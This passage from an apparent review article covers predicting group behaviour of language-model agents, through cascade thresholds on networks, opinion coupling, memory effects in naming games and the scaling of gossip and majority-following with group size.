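Each agent therefore behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at random before the cascade began. Given these thresholds, the order in which agents decide does not affect the final result.

### An illustrative calculation: three accounts each

Suppose that every agent in a hypothetical network follows exactly three accounts and that the links are random. The response values are the published ones. An agent that has just shared because of one contact has two other contacts. Early in the cascade, neither has seen any other sharer, so each has one sharer among its three contacts and shares with probability $f(1,3)$. One sharer therefore causes about $(3-1)\times f(1,3)$ further shares.

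| Post | $f(1,3)$ | Further shares per sharer |
|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Police should be defunded | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Migration must be limited | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A single seed can pass the post to three contacts. It causes about 2.5 shares of the gun post in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 6.6 in the third, so the post spreads. It causes 0.69, 0.32 and 0.15 shares of the police post in the same rounds, and that post dies out after about 1.3 shares in total.

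This shortcut ignores agents who see two sharers. They are rare when there are few seeds but matter when there are many, and the full mean-field calculation includes them. Let $\rho_0$ be the fraction of seeds and $q$ the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link shares. That agent is either a seed or has been persuaded by one or both of its other two contacts, so

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\big[\,2q(1-q)\,F(1,3) + q^2F(2,3)\,\big]$$

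Suppose that $f(2,3) = 0.9$ and $f(3,3) = 1$ for both posts, which are invented values, and that 1% of agents are seeds. A cascade growing from the seeds stops at the smallest solution, which is $q \approx 0.02$ for the police post and $q \approx 0.97$ for the gun post. Averaging over all three of an agent's contacts then gives the final share of sharers, about 2.3% for the police post and more than 99% for the gun post.

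Real networks mix agents with different numbers of contacts. If $p_k$ is the fraction of agents with $k$ contacts and $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number, the agent at the end of a random link has $k$ contacts with probability $w_k = k\,p_k/\langle k\rangle$, because well-connected agents sit at the end of more links. The equation becomes

$$q = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k \sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k)$$

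As $\rho_0$ rises, the smallest solution may suddenly disappear, leaving only a much larger one. At this tipping point, the predicted cascade jumps from a small part of the network to most of it.

### Predicted and observed tipping points

Baumann and Starnini define the tipping seed as the fraction of seeds at which the cascade reaches half of the agents. Their mean-field theory gives these values:

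| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be stopped | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

On the denser random network, the theory predicted tipping seeds of 5.8% to 21.1% across the four posts, and the real groups had tipping seeds of 5.9% to 20.6%. On the network with hubs, the predicted range was 4.4% to 13.3% and the measured range was 5.6% to 14.7%. Baumann and Starnini attribute deviations near the tipping points to the networks' finite size, since the theory strictly describes infinite networks.

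The gun post behaved differently on the sparsest network, where many agents have only one contact and so cannot pass anything on. There the value corresponding to 1.64 in the three-account example is only 0.79, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. A single sharer is not quite enough to spread the post widely, but the theory predicts that a seed of 1.6% will carry it to about 73% of the network. The real groups also tipped early, but at a seed of about 3%.

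### Why the fraction of sharers is not enough

Baumann and Starnini also made predictions without the number of contacts, to test whether it had to be measured. They averaged the response curves over all values of $k$, so that only the fraction $m/k$ mattered, and applied the same theory to the average. For three of the four posts, these predictions overestimated, on every network, how easily cascades would spread.

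The error was largest on the network with hubs. Only 11% of its agents have ten or more contacts, but these agents account for nearly all the different values of $k$, and so for 94% of the weight in the average. The averaged agent therefore responds much like a hub, which needs only a small fraction of its contacts to share before it does. With the averaged response, a seed of 1% or less sets off a global cascade, compared with tipping seeds of 4% to 13% with the degree-resolved response.

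Weighting the average reduces the error but does not solve the problem. The mean error in the final share of sharers was 14 percentage points with the plain average, 9 when each value of $k$ was weighted by the number of agents who have it, and 7.6 when it was weighted by how often a link leads to such an agent. A fixed correction cannot help either, because the direction of the error varies. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a probability of 0.45, but the measured value is 0.82. As a result, the average fails to predict a global cascade that does occur.

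Earlier work often measured a single response in groups where everyone sees everyone else. De Marzo and Castellano (2024) did this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* and found that a majority's influence weakens as the group grows. Baumann and Starnini imitated such a measurement by giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. A seed of 0.5% set off a global cascade on every network when they matched agents by the fraction of sharers among their contacts, but almost nothing spread when they matched them by the number of sharers.

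The degree-resolved prediction was also imperfect. The police post spread slightly earlier in the real groups than predicted, and on both random networks the real cascades were closer to the prediction from the averaged response. Errors in $f$ may have contributed, because a network close to its tipping point amplifies them. For example, if each extra sharer brings in 0.9 more, one extra sharer eventually becomes ten in total. But Baumann and Starnini identify no cause, and without an acceptance band there is no agreed way to decide whether the prediction failed.

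### The coupling gain, from pairs to groups

Yang had a similar problem with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, and reduced a response function to one number, the *coupling gain* $\gamma$. The experimenter shows an agent the opinion of one neighbour, repeats this for a range of neighbour opinions, and fits a straight line with slope $\gamma$ to the agent's updated opinions. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ ignores its neighbour, and one with $\gamma = 1$ adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

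Across five models, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-v4-pro. So if the neighbour's opinion moves from 20 to 80, Claude's answer rises by about 9 points and DeepSeek's by about 26. The 95% intervals were less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt did not change the estimates. A bare number not attributed to any neighbour moved the agents about as much, so the effect is not specifically social.

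In the standard Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change, each agent's next opinion is a mixture of its neighbours' average and its own initial opinion:

$$x^{t+1} = \gamma W x^t + (1-\gamma)\,x^0$$

Here $x^t$ lists all opinions in round $t$, and $W$ contains the weight each agent gives each neighbour. A larger $\gamma$ makes the final opinions more similar, so DeepSeek agents should converge most and Claude agents least. Yang tested this in discussions among six agents that exchanged written arguments.

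| Model | $\gamma$, one neighbour | Pull of a written group discussion | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 0.28 | at most 0.01 | 59–76 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 0.25 | at most 0.01 | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models with the lowest coupling gains converged and the other three stayed divided, the reverse of the predicted order. The gain was measured with one neighbour that gave only a number, whereas agents in the discussions read written arguments from a group. Both differences changed the gain. With five neighbours giving numbers instead of one, it rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. With one neighbour giving a written argument instead of a number, it rose to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 but fell to 0.27 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek agents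 thus responded to one neighbour's argument but hardly changed their positions in a group.

The measurement in the table's third column matches the discussions. Yang showed a single agent a set of written opinions centred away from its own and recorded how far it moved towards them. This distance, the group pull, separated the two convergent models from the other three, and the separation held on sparser networks, in groups of ten and with uneven starting opinions. Yang then added eleven open-weight models. Across all 16, the correlation between group pull and final spread was −0.70 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.48), so models with a stronger pull tended to end in closer agreement.

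A correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variation between models. One of them, Mixtral-8x22B, had a strong group pull, but its groups stayed divided. The measurement also predicts only how the models rank, not how large each group's final spread will be. On a ring where each agent heard only two others, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended with a spread of about 35, far more than when everyone heard everyone. A small spread may also arise without mutual influence if all the agents drift towards the model's own answer, which Yang checks with a separate test.

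### Is success guaranteed?

The success of the degree-resolved prediction is unsurprising. Each agent's decision was an independent random draw that depended only on the post, $m$ and $k$, and Baumann and Starnini had measured the probabilities for those same inputs with the same prompt. If we replace every agent with a random draw from $f(m,k)$, the simulated group must behave like the real one, apart from sampling error. A mismatch would be evidence of a fault in the software or the measurement, and we would learn little about agents from it. Baumann and Starnini themselves call the agreement "expected".

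Other parts of the study could have gone wrong. The mean-field theory might have been too crude for networks of 1,000 agents, because it assumes that the network has few short loops and that neighbouring agents' numbers of contacts are unrelated. The experiment also tested the claim that an agent responds only to the fraction of sharers, and refuted it for this model and prompt. That result is more informative, because researchers had made this simplification without checking it. Yang's forecast was less exact but riskier, since one reaction to a prepared set of arguments might not have predicted the end of a four-round discussion.

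Predicting a group's behavior can take more queries than running the group. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post for their measurements. A cascade on the denser random network takes at most about 5,000, because an agent receives no more than one query per contact, so two million queries would be enough for 400 real cascades. But nearly all of the measurement queries were for hubs. No agent on the random networks had more than 18 contacts, and measuring every combination up to 18 takes about 34,000 queries, as many as seven cascades. The results then apply to any network without larger hubs, as long as the theory's assumptions hold there.

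### Agents with memory

When agents remember, their successive decisions are no longer independent, and the formula for $F(m,k)$ stops working. The experimenter has to measure a response for every possible state of the memory. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did so for a naming game with two words, in which each agent's prompt lists its last five meetings. A meeting has four possible outcomes, because each partner can choose either word, so the number of memory states with up to $H$ meetings is

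$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^H = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(4^{H+1}-1\big)$$

For $H = 5$ this is 1,365. In each state, Flint and colleagues read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words, instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Their mean-field theory tracks the fraction $y_a$ of agents in each memory state $a$:

$$\frac{dy_a}{dt} = \sum_{b,c} T_{bc\to a}\,y_b\,y_c \;-\; y_a$$

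Agents leave state $a$ when they take part in a new meeting, and $T_{bc\to a}$ is the probability that an agent in state $b$ enters state $a$ after meeting one in state $c$. The equations account for the usual outcome, in which agents agree on one word, and for the exceptions. For example, they predict that agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable among Llama agents, and large simulated groups did not settle on either word. Flint and colleagues also compared simulations based on the stored probabilities with direct runs of the language models, and report that the results matched closely.

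This extends the method to agents with memory, but the measurement still has to cover everything the agent can respond to, which quickly becomes impractical. A memory of ten meetings has about 1.4 million states, and a free-text memory has too many to list.

Memory can also make the mean-field calculation wrong, even when the response function is complete. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities to simulate agents on networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won as in a group where any two agents can meet, and in the other two the result reversed. Among 10,000 agents with GPT-4o's probabilities, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed partners. Agents who keep meeting the same partners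 build up related memories, which a mean-field theory treats as independent.

Such correlations can also produce agreement. In a fully mixed group, Llama agents never reach consensus on two of the word pairs, but one of those pairs did reach consensus on sparse networks with fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting, the consensus disappeared. They used stored probabilities throughout, so these reversals are predictions that someone could test with live agents.

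Memory often changes the outcome too much to leave it out of the measurement. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was near. With assigned personalities and no memory, they formed stable cooperative clusters. As memory length increased, the clusters began to form and collapse in cycles and then gave way to scattered defection, so a forecast based on memoryless agents would have missed the collapse.

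*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which two agents kept the prompts that defined their characters but swapped memories and conversation histories. Their behaviour followed the memory. In all 88 passages the two agents wrote before acting, the wording was closer to that of the agent whose memory they now carried. The test covered only one pair of agents, but if the result is typical, measurements of a fresh agent with the right character prompt would be a poor predictor of how the same agent behaves after a day in the group.

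### Free text and personas

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested whether a simple response function can still work when agents write to each other. In most of their experiments, 32 agents with different personas answered a mathematics question or took a side on a political statement, exchanged short messages for eight rounds, and saw only the latest messages. Some links were friendly and others unfriendly. The basic form of the model gives the probability that agent $i$ takes the positive side in the next round as

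$$P(s_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}s_j + g_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the side that agent $j$ takes, $J_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a friendly link and $-1$ for an unfriendly one, $\beta$ is the strength of social influence, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning. The version that worked best has separate strengths for the two kinds of link. The content of the messages does not appear in it.

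The model was right in 75% to 86% of cases when it predicted the next round, and in 61% to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions. These scores weight changes of opinion as heavily as non-changes, so a rule that always predicts no change scores only 50% for the next round. The result supports the idea that a compact response function can describe agents that write free text. It does not show that we can obtain that function from isolated agents, because El and colleagues estimated the parameters from the behaviour of agents in groups before applying them to new questions.

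A single group's outcome is also only partly predictable. El and colleagues repeated runs with identical personas, questions and networks, and the repeats often ended differently, so the researchers compared proportions of outcomes, such as the share of groups that keep their initial majority. The predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics.

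Predicting individual agents better does not always improve the forecast for the group. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of these runs with several simpler response functions. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in 15 of 16 settings. But on new questions, the average error in predicting the group's mean opinion changed by only 0.0005 on a scale from −1 to 1, well within the uncertainty.

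When Llama agents discussed politics on unfamiliar networks, information about neighbours improved the individual predictions but raised the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A model with no interaction had a group error of only 0.17. Itkin picked this example after seeing the results because it showed the reversal so clearly, so it is not typical. But the mechanism is general. A test of individual predictions starts each round from the agents' real opinions, while a group forecast starts from its own previous output, so small errors can build up. An experimenter therefore has to check the group forecast itself, even if the response function fits well.

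### Groups that mix models

In a mixed group, an agent's response may depend on which model it is responding to. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same text to classify. When the two agents disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. The tests covered seven open-weight models and three tasks, with ten repetitions per text.

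How an agent answered alone was a poor guide to how easily another agent could persuade it. Gemma-27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the texts in a sarcasm task, but after it heard a dissenting peer, its probability of giving the peer's answer rose by an average of 0.89. Measurements on copies of one model were also a poor guide to how different models would influence each other. GPT-OSS-20B was 17% to 79% less open to influence from other models than from a copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama-70B was 13% to 27% more open.

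Strictly, a group that mixes seven models needs 49 response functions, one for each combination of listener and speaker. A simpler approximation may be good enough, because susceptibility varied about twice as much between listeners as persuasiveness did between speakers. The results of El and colleagues also suggest this. They ran mixed groups of 32 GPT-5.6-sol agents and 32 DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, and their model predicted the next round with about 80% accuracy and all eight rounds with nearly 70%. But the model had again learned its parameters from groups. Laustsen and colleagues measured pairs and made no forecast for a larger group, so no one has yet tested whether separate measurements of a mixed group's members can predict the group's behavior.

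## Predicting how an effect changes with group size

A response function describes what an agent does with the information it receives. When a group grows, that information can change even if the agents do not. Suppose a program pairs ten agents at random in every round. Any two agents meet about once in nine rounds, so a defector soon faces someone it has cheated. Among 10,000 agents, the same two meet about once in 10,000 rounds, so a rule to repay defection with defection almost never applies.

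Adding agents to a group can change how each agent responds, for example if each has to read a list of 1,000 opinions instead of ten. It can also distort the measurement. If each agent independently obeys a norm 99% of the time, everyone in a group of ten obeys it in about 90% of rounds, but everyone in a group of 1,000 does so in only about 0.004% of rounds. An experimenter who records only whether everyone complied will report that the norm collapsed in the larger group, even though each agent was just as likely to obey it.

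Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, describe an audit that separates these causes. It is meant to predict whether a mechanism such as gossip or punishment will still work in a large group, before anyone pays for a large run.

### Exposure times response

The audit rests on one equation:

$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}$$

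Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $E(N)$ is the mechanism's effect, the difference in behaviour between a population with the mechanism and a matched population without it. Each $j$ is a *pathway*, a route by which the mechanism can reach a decision, such as a report about the agent's current partner. The *exposure* $q_j(N)$ is the fraction of decisions that the pathway reaches, and the *gain* $\Delta_j(N)$ is the change in behaviour that one exposure causes. The last term covers pathways that alter each other's effects, for instance if agents react more strongly to gossip after seeing a bad reputation score.

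With a single pathway, the equation follows from averaging. Suppose agents give to a partner with probability $a$ if they have seen a report and $b$ if they have not. If agents have seen a report in a fraction $q$ of decisions, the overall giving rate is $qa + (1-q)b$. Subtracting the baseline $b$ leaves $q(a-b)$, which is the exposure $q$ times the gain $a-b$.

An experimenter can often calculate $q$ from the simulation's code, which fixes who meets whom and how long messages last. For language-model agents, the experimenter has to measure $\Delta$ on single decisions. Wu and Xiao predict the total effect only if they have listed every active pathway, know each exposure and gain, have shown that the gains hold over the range of group sizes, and have either specified the interactions or shown that they are negligible. Otherwise they label the total "unidentified" and publish only the predictions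 for separate pathways.

Wu and Xiao declined to make a forecast for a square lattice of language-model agents studied in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026). De Nobili measured how strongly the group's overall alignment fluctuated at the point where it was least stable. Among independent agents, this peak would not grow with the lattice. With llama3.1:8b, it grew roughly in proportion to the length of the lattice's side, a sign of weak cooperation between agents. Elsewhere it grew in proportion to the number of agents, but those agents had a built-in bias towards one answer, and the peak only marked where that bias weakened. Forecasting the total effect would have required separate measurements of the agents' bias and their influence on each other. Wu and Xiao record the cases where they decline to forecast but don't count them as successes, since a forecaster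 who always declines can never be wrong.

### Changing one term at a time

Wu and Xiao first tested the audit on agents that follow fixed rules. In one simulation, some agents always defected and others played tit for tat, cooperating unless they remembered that their current partner had defected at their last meeting. Agents met at random for 50 rounds per generation, and successful strategies spread. Cooperation collapsed at a group size between 20 and 40. In a group of 20, an agent meets each of the others about 2.6 times in 50 rounds, but in a group of 40 this falls to about 1.3 times, so most defections go unanswered. When Wu and Xiao kept each agent's partners the same, cooperation returned. On a ring where agents imitated their most successful neighbour, a minority of cooperators survived at every size from 10 to 100,000, because neighbours keep meeting however large the ring is.

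Two more pairs of simulations had the same structure. In the first pair, agents adopted the majority opinion in a small sample. They reached consensus at every group size when the sample came from the whole population, but when it came from neighbours on a ring, groups of about 30 or more settled into separate blocks of opinion and stopped changing. In the second pair, each agent had a private hint that was right 60% of the time. A majority vote over independent hints became almost perfectly accurate as the group grew. When agents instead decided one after another and followed whichever option was ahead by two or more, accuracy stayed near 69% at every size, because only about four agents ever used their own hints.

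Wu and Xiao built their checklist from these three pairs, so the pairs illustrate the audit but can't test it. A later experiment varied only whether the drop in agents' reputations after each defection was divided by $N$. With the division, the effect on giving shrank from −0.43 to zero as the population grew, while without it the effect stayed near −0.45.

The gossip simulation illustrates the whole equation. Agents gave to their partners 65% of the time on average. An agent that did not receive a gift told four randomly chosen agents, and anyone who had heard a report about a partner became one-fifth as likely to give, which lowered the probability from 0.65 to 0.13. The gain was therefore $0.13 - 0.65 = -0.52$. In a second version, a public record replaced the private reports, so everyone could see every defection.

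| Version | Agents | Decisions with a report | Effect from $q\Delta$ | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reports | 10 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.387 |
| Private reports | 1,000 | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Public record | 10 to 1,000 | about 0.93 | −0.48 | about −0.48 |

The agents followed the same rule throughout. Private gossip stopped working because reports reached hardly any of the relevant decisions, and the public record prevented that failure. Since the code fixes the gain, the agreement in the last two columns is mostly a check on the arithmetic and is little evidence about whether real agents would keep responding in the same way.

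The equation also separates the size of an effect from its sign. In a variant where victims responded to punishment in the opposite way, the effect changed sign but still shrank as the population grew. Wu and Xiao had wrongly predicted the sign in an early gossip design, and afterwards treated it as a property of each implementation.

### Why gossip fails at reach times lifetime

In a large population, where gossip has little effect, each agent withholds a gift in about 35% of rounds, and each victim tells four others. So about $0.35 \times 4 = 1.4$ new reports about any given agent appear per round. The private reports in the table lasted ten rounds on average, so about 14 reports about that agent are in circulation at any time.

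The number 14 does not depend on the size of the population. With 1,000 agents, those 14 reports are spread over 999 possible partners, and the next partner holds one with probability $14/999 \approx 0.014$. Wu and Xiao measured 0.013. In general, if $k$ is the rate of withholding, $f$ the number of recipients and $\tau$ the lifetime of a report,

$$q \approx \frac{k f \tau}{N-1}$$

Suppose gossip counts as having failed once fewer than 20% of decisions come with a report. By the formula, this happens at about $14/0.2 = 70$ agents. If victims tell eight agents instead of four, or reports last 20 rounds instead of ten, 28 reports circulate and the failure point doubles to about 140. The population at which gossip fails, $N_c$, is therefore proportional to reach times lifetime, $f\tau$, as long as the rate of withholding stays the same. The formula is wrong for very small groups, where the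 same recipient gets several reports about one agent. For ten agents, it gives a share of $14/9$, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1.

To test the law, Wu and Xiao varied $f$ and $\tau$, found $N_c$ for each combination, and fitted $N_c \propto (f\tau)^x$. The law requires $x = 1$. In the first registered test, the exponent was 0.245, outside the range they had specified. At that value, doubling the reach raises the failure point by only 19%.

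One possible reason is that agents in this design could remember at most 20 reports. Once an agent's memory is full, every new report displaces an old one, so sending more gossip shortens the life of all gossip. Wu and Xiao approximate the effective lifetime as

$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of reports that reach an agent per round and $M$ is the number it can hold. With a nominal lifetime of ten rounds, two arrivals per round and 20 places, a report lasts only five rounds.

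They then registered an amended test with unlimited memory. The exponent was 1.00, with intervals inside 0.97 to 1.04. Two combinations of $f$ and $\tau$ with the same product failed at the same population, 63.1.

But the amended test also changed the definition of failure. The first test counted a combination as failing when its coverage fell to half of its own plateau, while the second used fixed levels of 20%, 30% and 40%. A relative definition can flatten the exponent even if memory has no effect. If one combination levels off at 90% coverage and another at 30%, the first fails at 45% and the second only at 15%, which makes the stronger gossip appear to fail too soon. So the result of 1.00 shows that the law holds with unlimited memory and a fixed threshold, but not that memory caused the first test to fail, or that $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ would correct the earlier data, as Wu and Xiao acknowledge.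 Two further runs, one with each change alone, could separate the explanations.

### Counts and percentages

Researchers can tell from the code what a language-model agent is shown, but not which part of that information affects its decision. Wu and Xiao gave single agents a choice between keeping one credit and giving it up so that a partner would receive three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave every time when it had no information about the partner. It never gave after one report that the partner had kept a credit, but always gave when the same report was about somebody else.

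Five of the six model configurations responded in this direction, though Claude Opus 4.8 still gave half the time. The exception was DeepSeek v4-flash with reasoning off, which gave every time despite the report, while the same model with reasoning on never gave.

They then varied the number of reports and the stated size of the population. One wording included only the number of participants who had complained. Another added the total and a percentage, as in "25 of the 200 participants (12.5%)". The table shows how often agents gave after 25 reports, with 24 decisions per cell.

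| Model and wording | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, count | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, percentage | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, count | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning, percentage | 4% | 33% | 54% |

Wu and Xiao found no effect of population size in any of four models when gossip was expressed as a count, but both models they tested with percentages became more forgiving as the population grew. If a fixed number of complaints reaches each agent, gossip expressed as a percentage will therefore have less effect in a large society, while the same gossip expressed as a count may have as much effect as before. An experimenter could produce either result by changing the prompt template.

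The rows for the two wordings are not directly comparable, because the count reports were milder (participants said that the partner "sometimes" kept the credit), so the evidence is the trend along each row. With 24 decisions per cell, a modest effect of group size could also have gone unnoticed in the count rows. Including percentages does not make every model sensitive to group size. In a separate comparison, giving fell to 17% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash after a report from "3 of the 1000 participants (0.3%)", and neither model ever gave after a report from "3 of the 8 participants (37.5%)".

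Finally, Wu and Xiao combined the parts in a small society. Language models made the decisions, ordinary code passed on the reports, and one scripted defector started the process. With eight agents, the reports led to ten sanctions, some of them against agents that had themselves withheld a credit as punishment. With 64 agents, there were no sanctions in 945 opportunities, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

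With the final round excluded, the measured exposures and gains added up exactly to the total effect at both sizes. At 64 agents, this shows only that zero exposure produced zero effect. The registered verdicts for the whole run failed because agents that know a round is the last one tend to defect regardless of what they have heard.

### Other people's code and changing models

To test their audit beyond their own simulations, Wu and Xiao applied it to Axelrod-Python, a public library for tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, without modifying the code. One pool included Grudger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects and never cooperates again. Each player had a fixed total number of turns, so adding players shortened every match. Wu and Xiao predicted that a payoff advantage of 0.087 per turn among 24 players would become a disadvantage of 1.575 among 48, and that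 the advantage would persist if match length were fixed. All 20 predicted values were exactly right. Because the games were deterministic, this result verifies their derivation without statistical uncertainty.

On a published model of agents with limited memory, the method correctly predicted the collapse, but the collapse occurred at 2 to 2.5 times the predicted population. For now, the method is more useful for choosing which group sizes to test than for locating a threshold.

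Wu and Xiao's test on language models had mixed results. Before running it, they predicted how often DeepSeek with reasoning would give after seeing three reports stated as a percentage, in populations of 8, 40, 200 and 1,000. The observed rates of 0%, 50%, 71% and 88% met all six criteria. Two of the criteria were numerical predictions of 39.6% for the population of 40 and 68.2% for the population of 200, with generous margins of plus or minus 20 percentage points. Their prediction that Claude Sonnet 5 would be insensitive to population size failed all four of its criteria. Further probes suggested that Claude ignores percentages below a threshold and reacts sharply above it. Wu and Xiao logged the predictions internally, with no copy held outside the project, but they do publish a list of twelve tests that failed, were inconclusive or were badly specified.

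Commercial models also change between measurements. The rate at which uninformed agents gave rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name stayed the same. If a report stops an agent from giving and reaches half of all decisions, the predicted effect would be −0.30 with the first baseline and about −0.47 with the second. Measuring the baseline again on the day of the experiment corrects the forecast, but a number published a week earlier would be out of date.

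The directions of effects were more stable. In repeated tests, a report about the current partner continued to reduce giving, a report about a third party continued to have no detectable effect, and population size still had no detectable effect on the response to counts. Not every contrast was stable, however, as one version of a model responded strongly to percentages and another did not. These results complicate Meehl's argument that numerical predictions are riskier and so more informative, because a precise prediction about a commercial model may fail only because the provider has changed something. An experimenter can reduce this problem by using a model with open weights, or by stating the prediction as a function of a baseline measured on the day of the test.

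### Ceilings and short observation windows

Measurement can create an apparent effect of group size or hide a real one. One cause is a *ceiling* on cooperation. If nobody defects, punishment can't increase cooperation, so it will appear to have no effect at any group size. In full games with language-model agents, Wu and Xiao found that nearly all agents cooperated in every round except the last, under twelve versions of the prompt and even when the researchers changed the costs and benefits. They had the same problem earlier with rule-based agents. After they adjusted that simulation so that about 80% of agents cooperated, punishment had an effect, which was about equal at all sizes.

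A test can also mislead if it ends too soon. Large groups often need longer to agree, so a fixed number of rounds can make slow agreement look like no agreement. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), every group reached 95% agreement on names for a set of objects, but larger groups consistently took longer. Twenty agents naming ten objects needed about 4,570 rounds on average. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 rounds would probably have concluded that twenty agents cannot agree on names.

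Even a study designed to measure this slowdown can underestimate it. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) estimates an exponent for the growth of consensus time with group size, but reports it only as a lower bound, because some runs had not finished by the deadline and their full times would have raised the estimate. The largest groups were also only about three times the size of the smallest, which is too narrow a range to extrapolate to thousands of agents.

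The remedy is to extend some of the unfinished runs. A group that then reaches agreement was slow, and one that still doesn't may be stuck. Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 rounds, a hundred times the limit in an earlier study by Flint and colleagues, and some of their groups took twelve times as long to agree when each agent had only four partners as when any two agents could interact.

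### Following a majority and agreeing in pairs

Several other studies find that larger groups do worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), strategies evolved in three games that set private gain against the common good. Groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish in all three games, while groups of four preserved some cooperation in two. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes a guessing game in which players receive feedback only on the group's combined result. Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, but the models' performance often fell more. In larger groups, more people kept the same guess throughout, which left fewer players to coordinate, but no language-model agent ever did this.

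De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found a limit on group size in a simpler task. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose between two meaningless options. If $m$ is the average opinion, from −1 to 1, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

The *majority force* $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When $\beta = 1$ and 60% of the group hold an opinion, an agent chooses it about 60% of the time, so the majority barely grows. With $\beta = 4$, the agent chooses it 83% of the time.

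A majority can grow without becoming unanimous, because each agent in a group that has almost agreed still dissents with probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. The expected number of dissenters is therefore about $Ne^{-2\beta}$, which falls below one when $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, or about 2.2 for 80 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that can readily agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though they ran the group of 1,000 only once.

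In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that this limit comes from reading the list. When he added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, $\beta$ no longer fell with group size. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities at every size without the totals. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in simple counting as lists grew. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance also did not depend on list length. He takes this as support for his explanation, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o can find the majority when asked to, but does not reliably do so when asked for its own opinion.

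The two studies also define consensus differently. Itkin requires only a lasting majority, which exists in a group of any size if $\beta$ stays above 1. DeepSeek's $\beta$ was about 1.9, so Itkin finds no limit on group size for it. At that value, about 97% of a large group would end up on one side. Complete agreement is a stricter standard, and the same $\beta$ is enough to reach it only in groups of up to about 45 agents.

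Group size had a different effect in naming games, where agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group. Flint and colleagues found that larger groups were more predictable. Among GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few chance agreements at the start can decide which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one.

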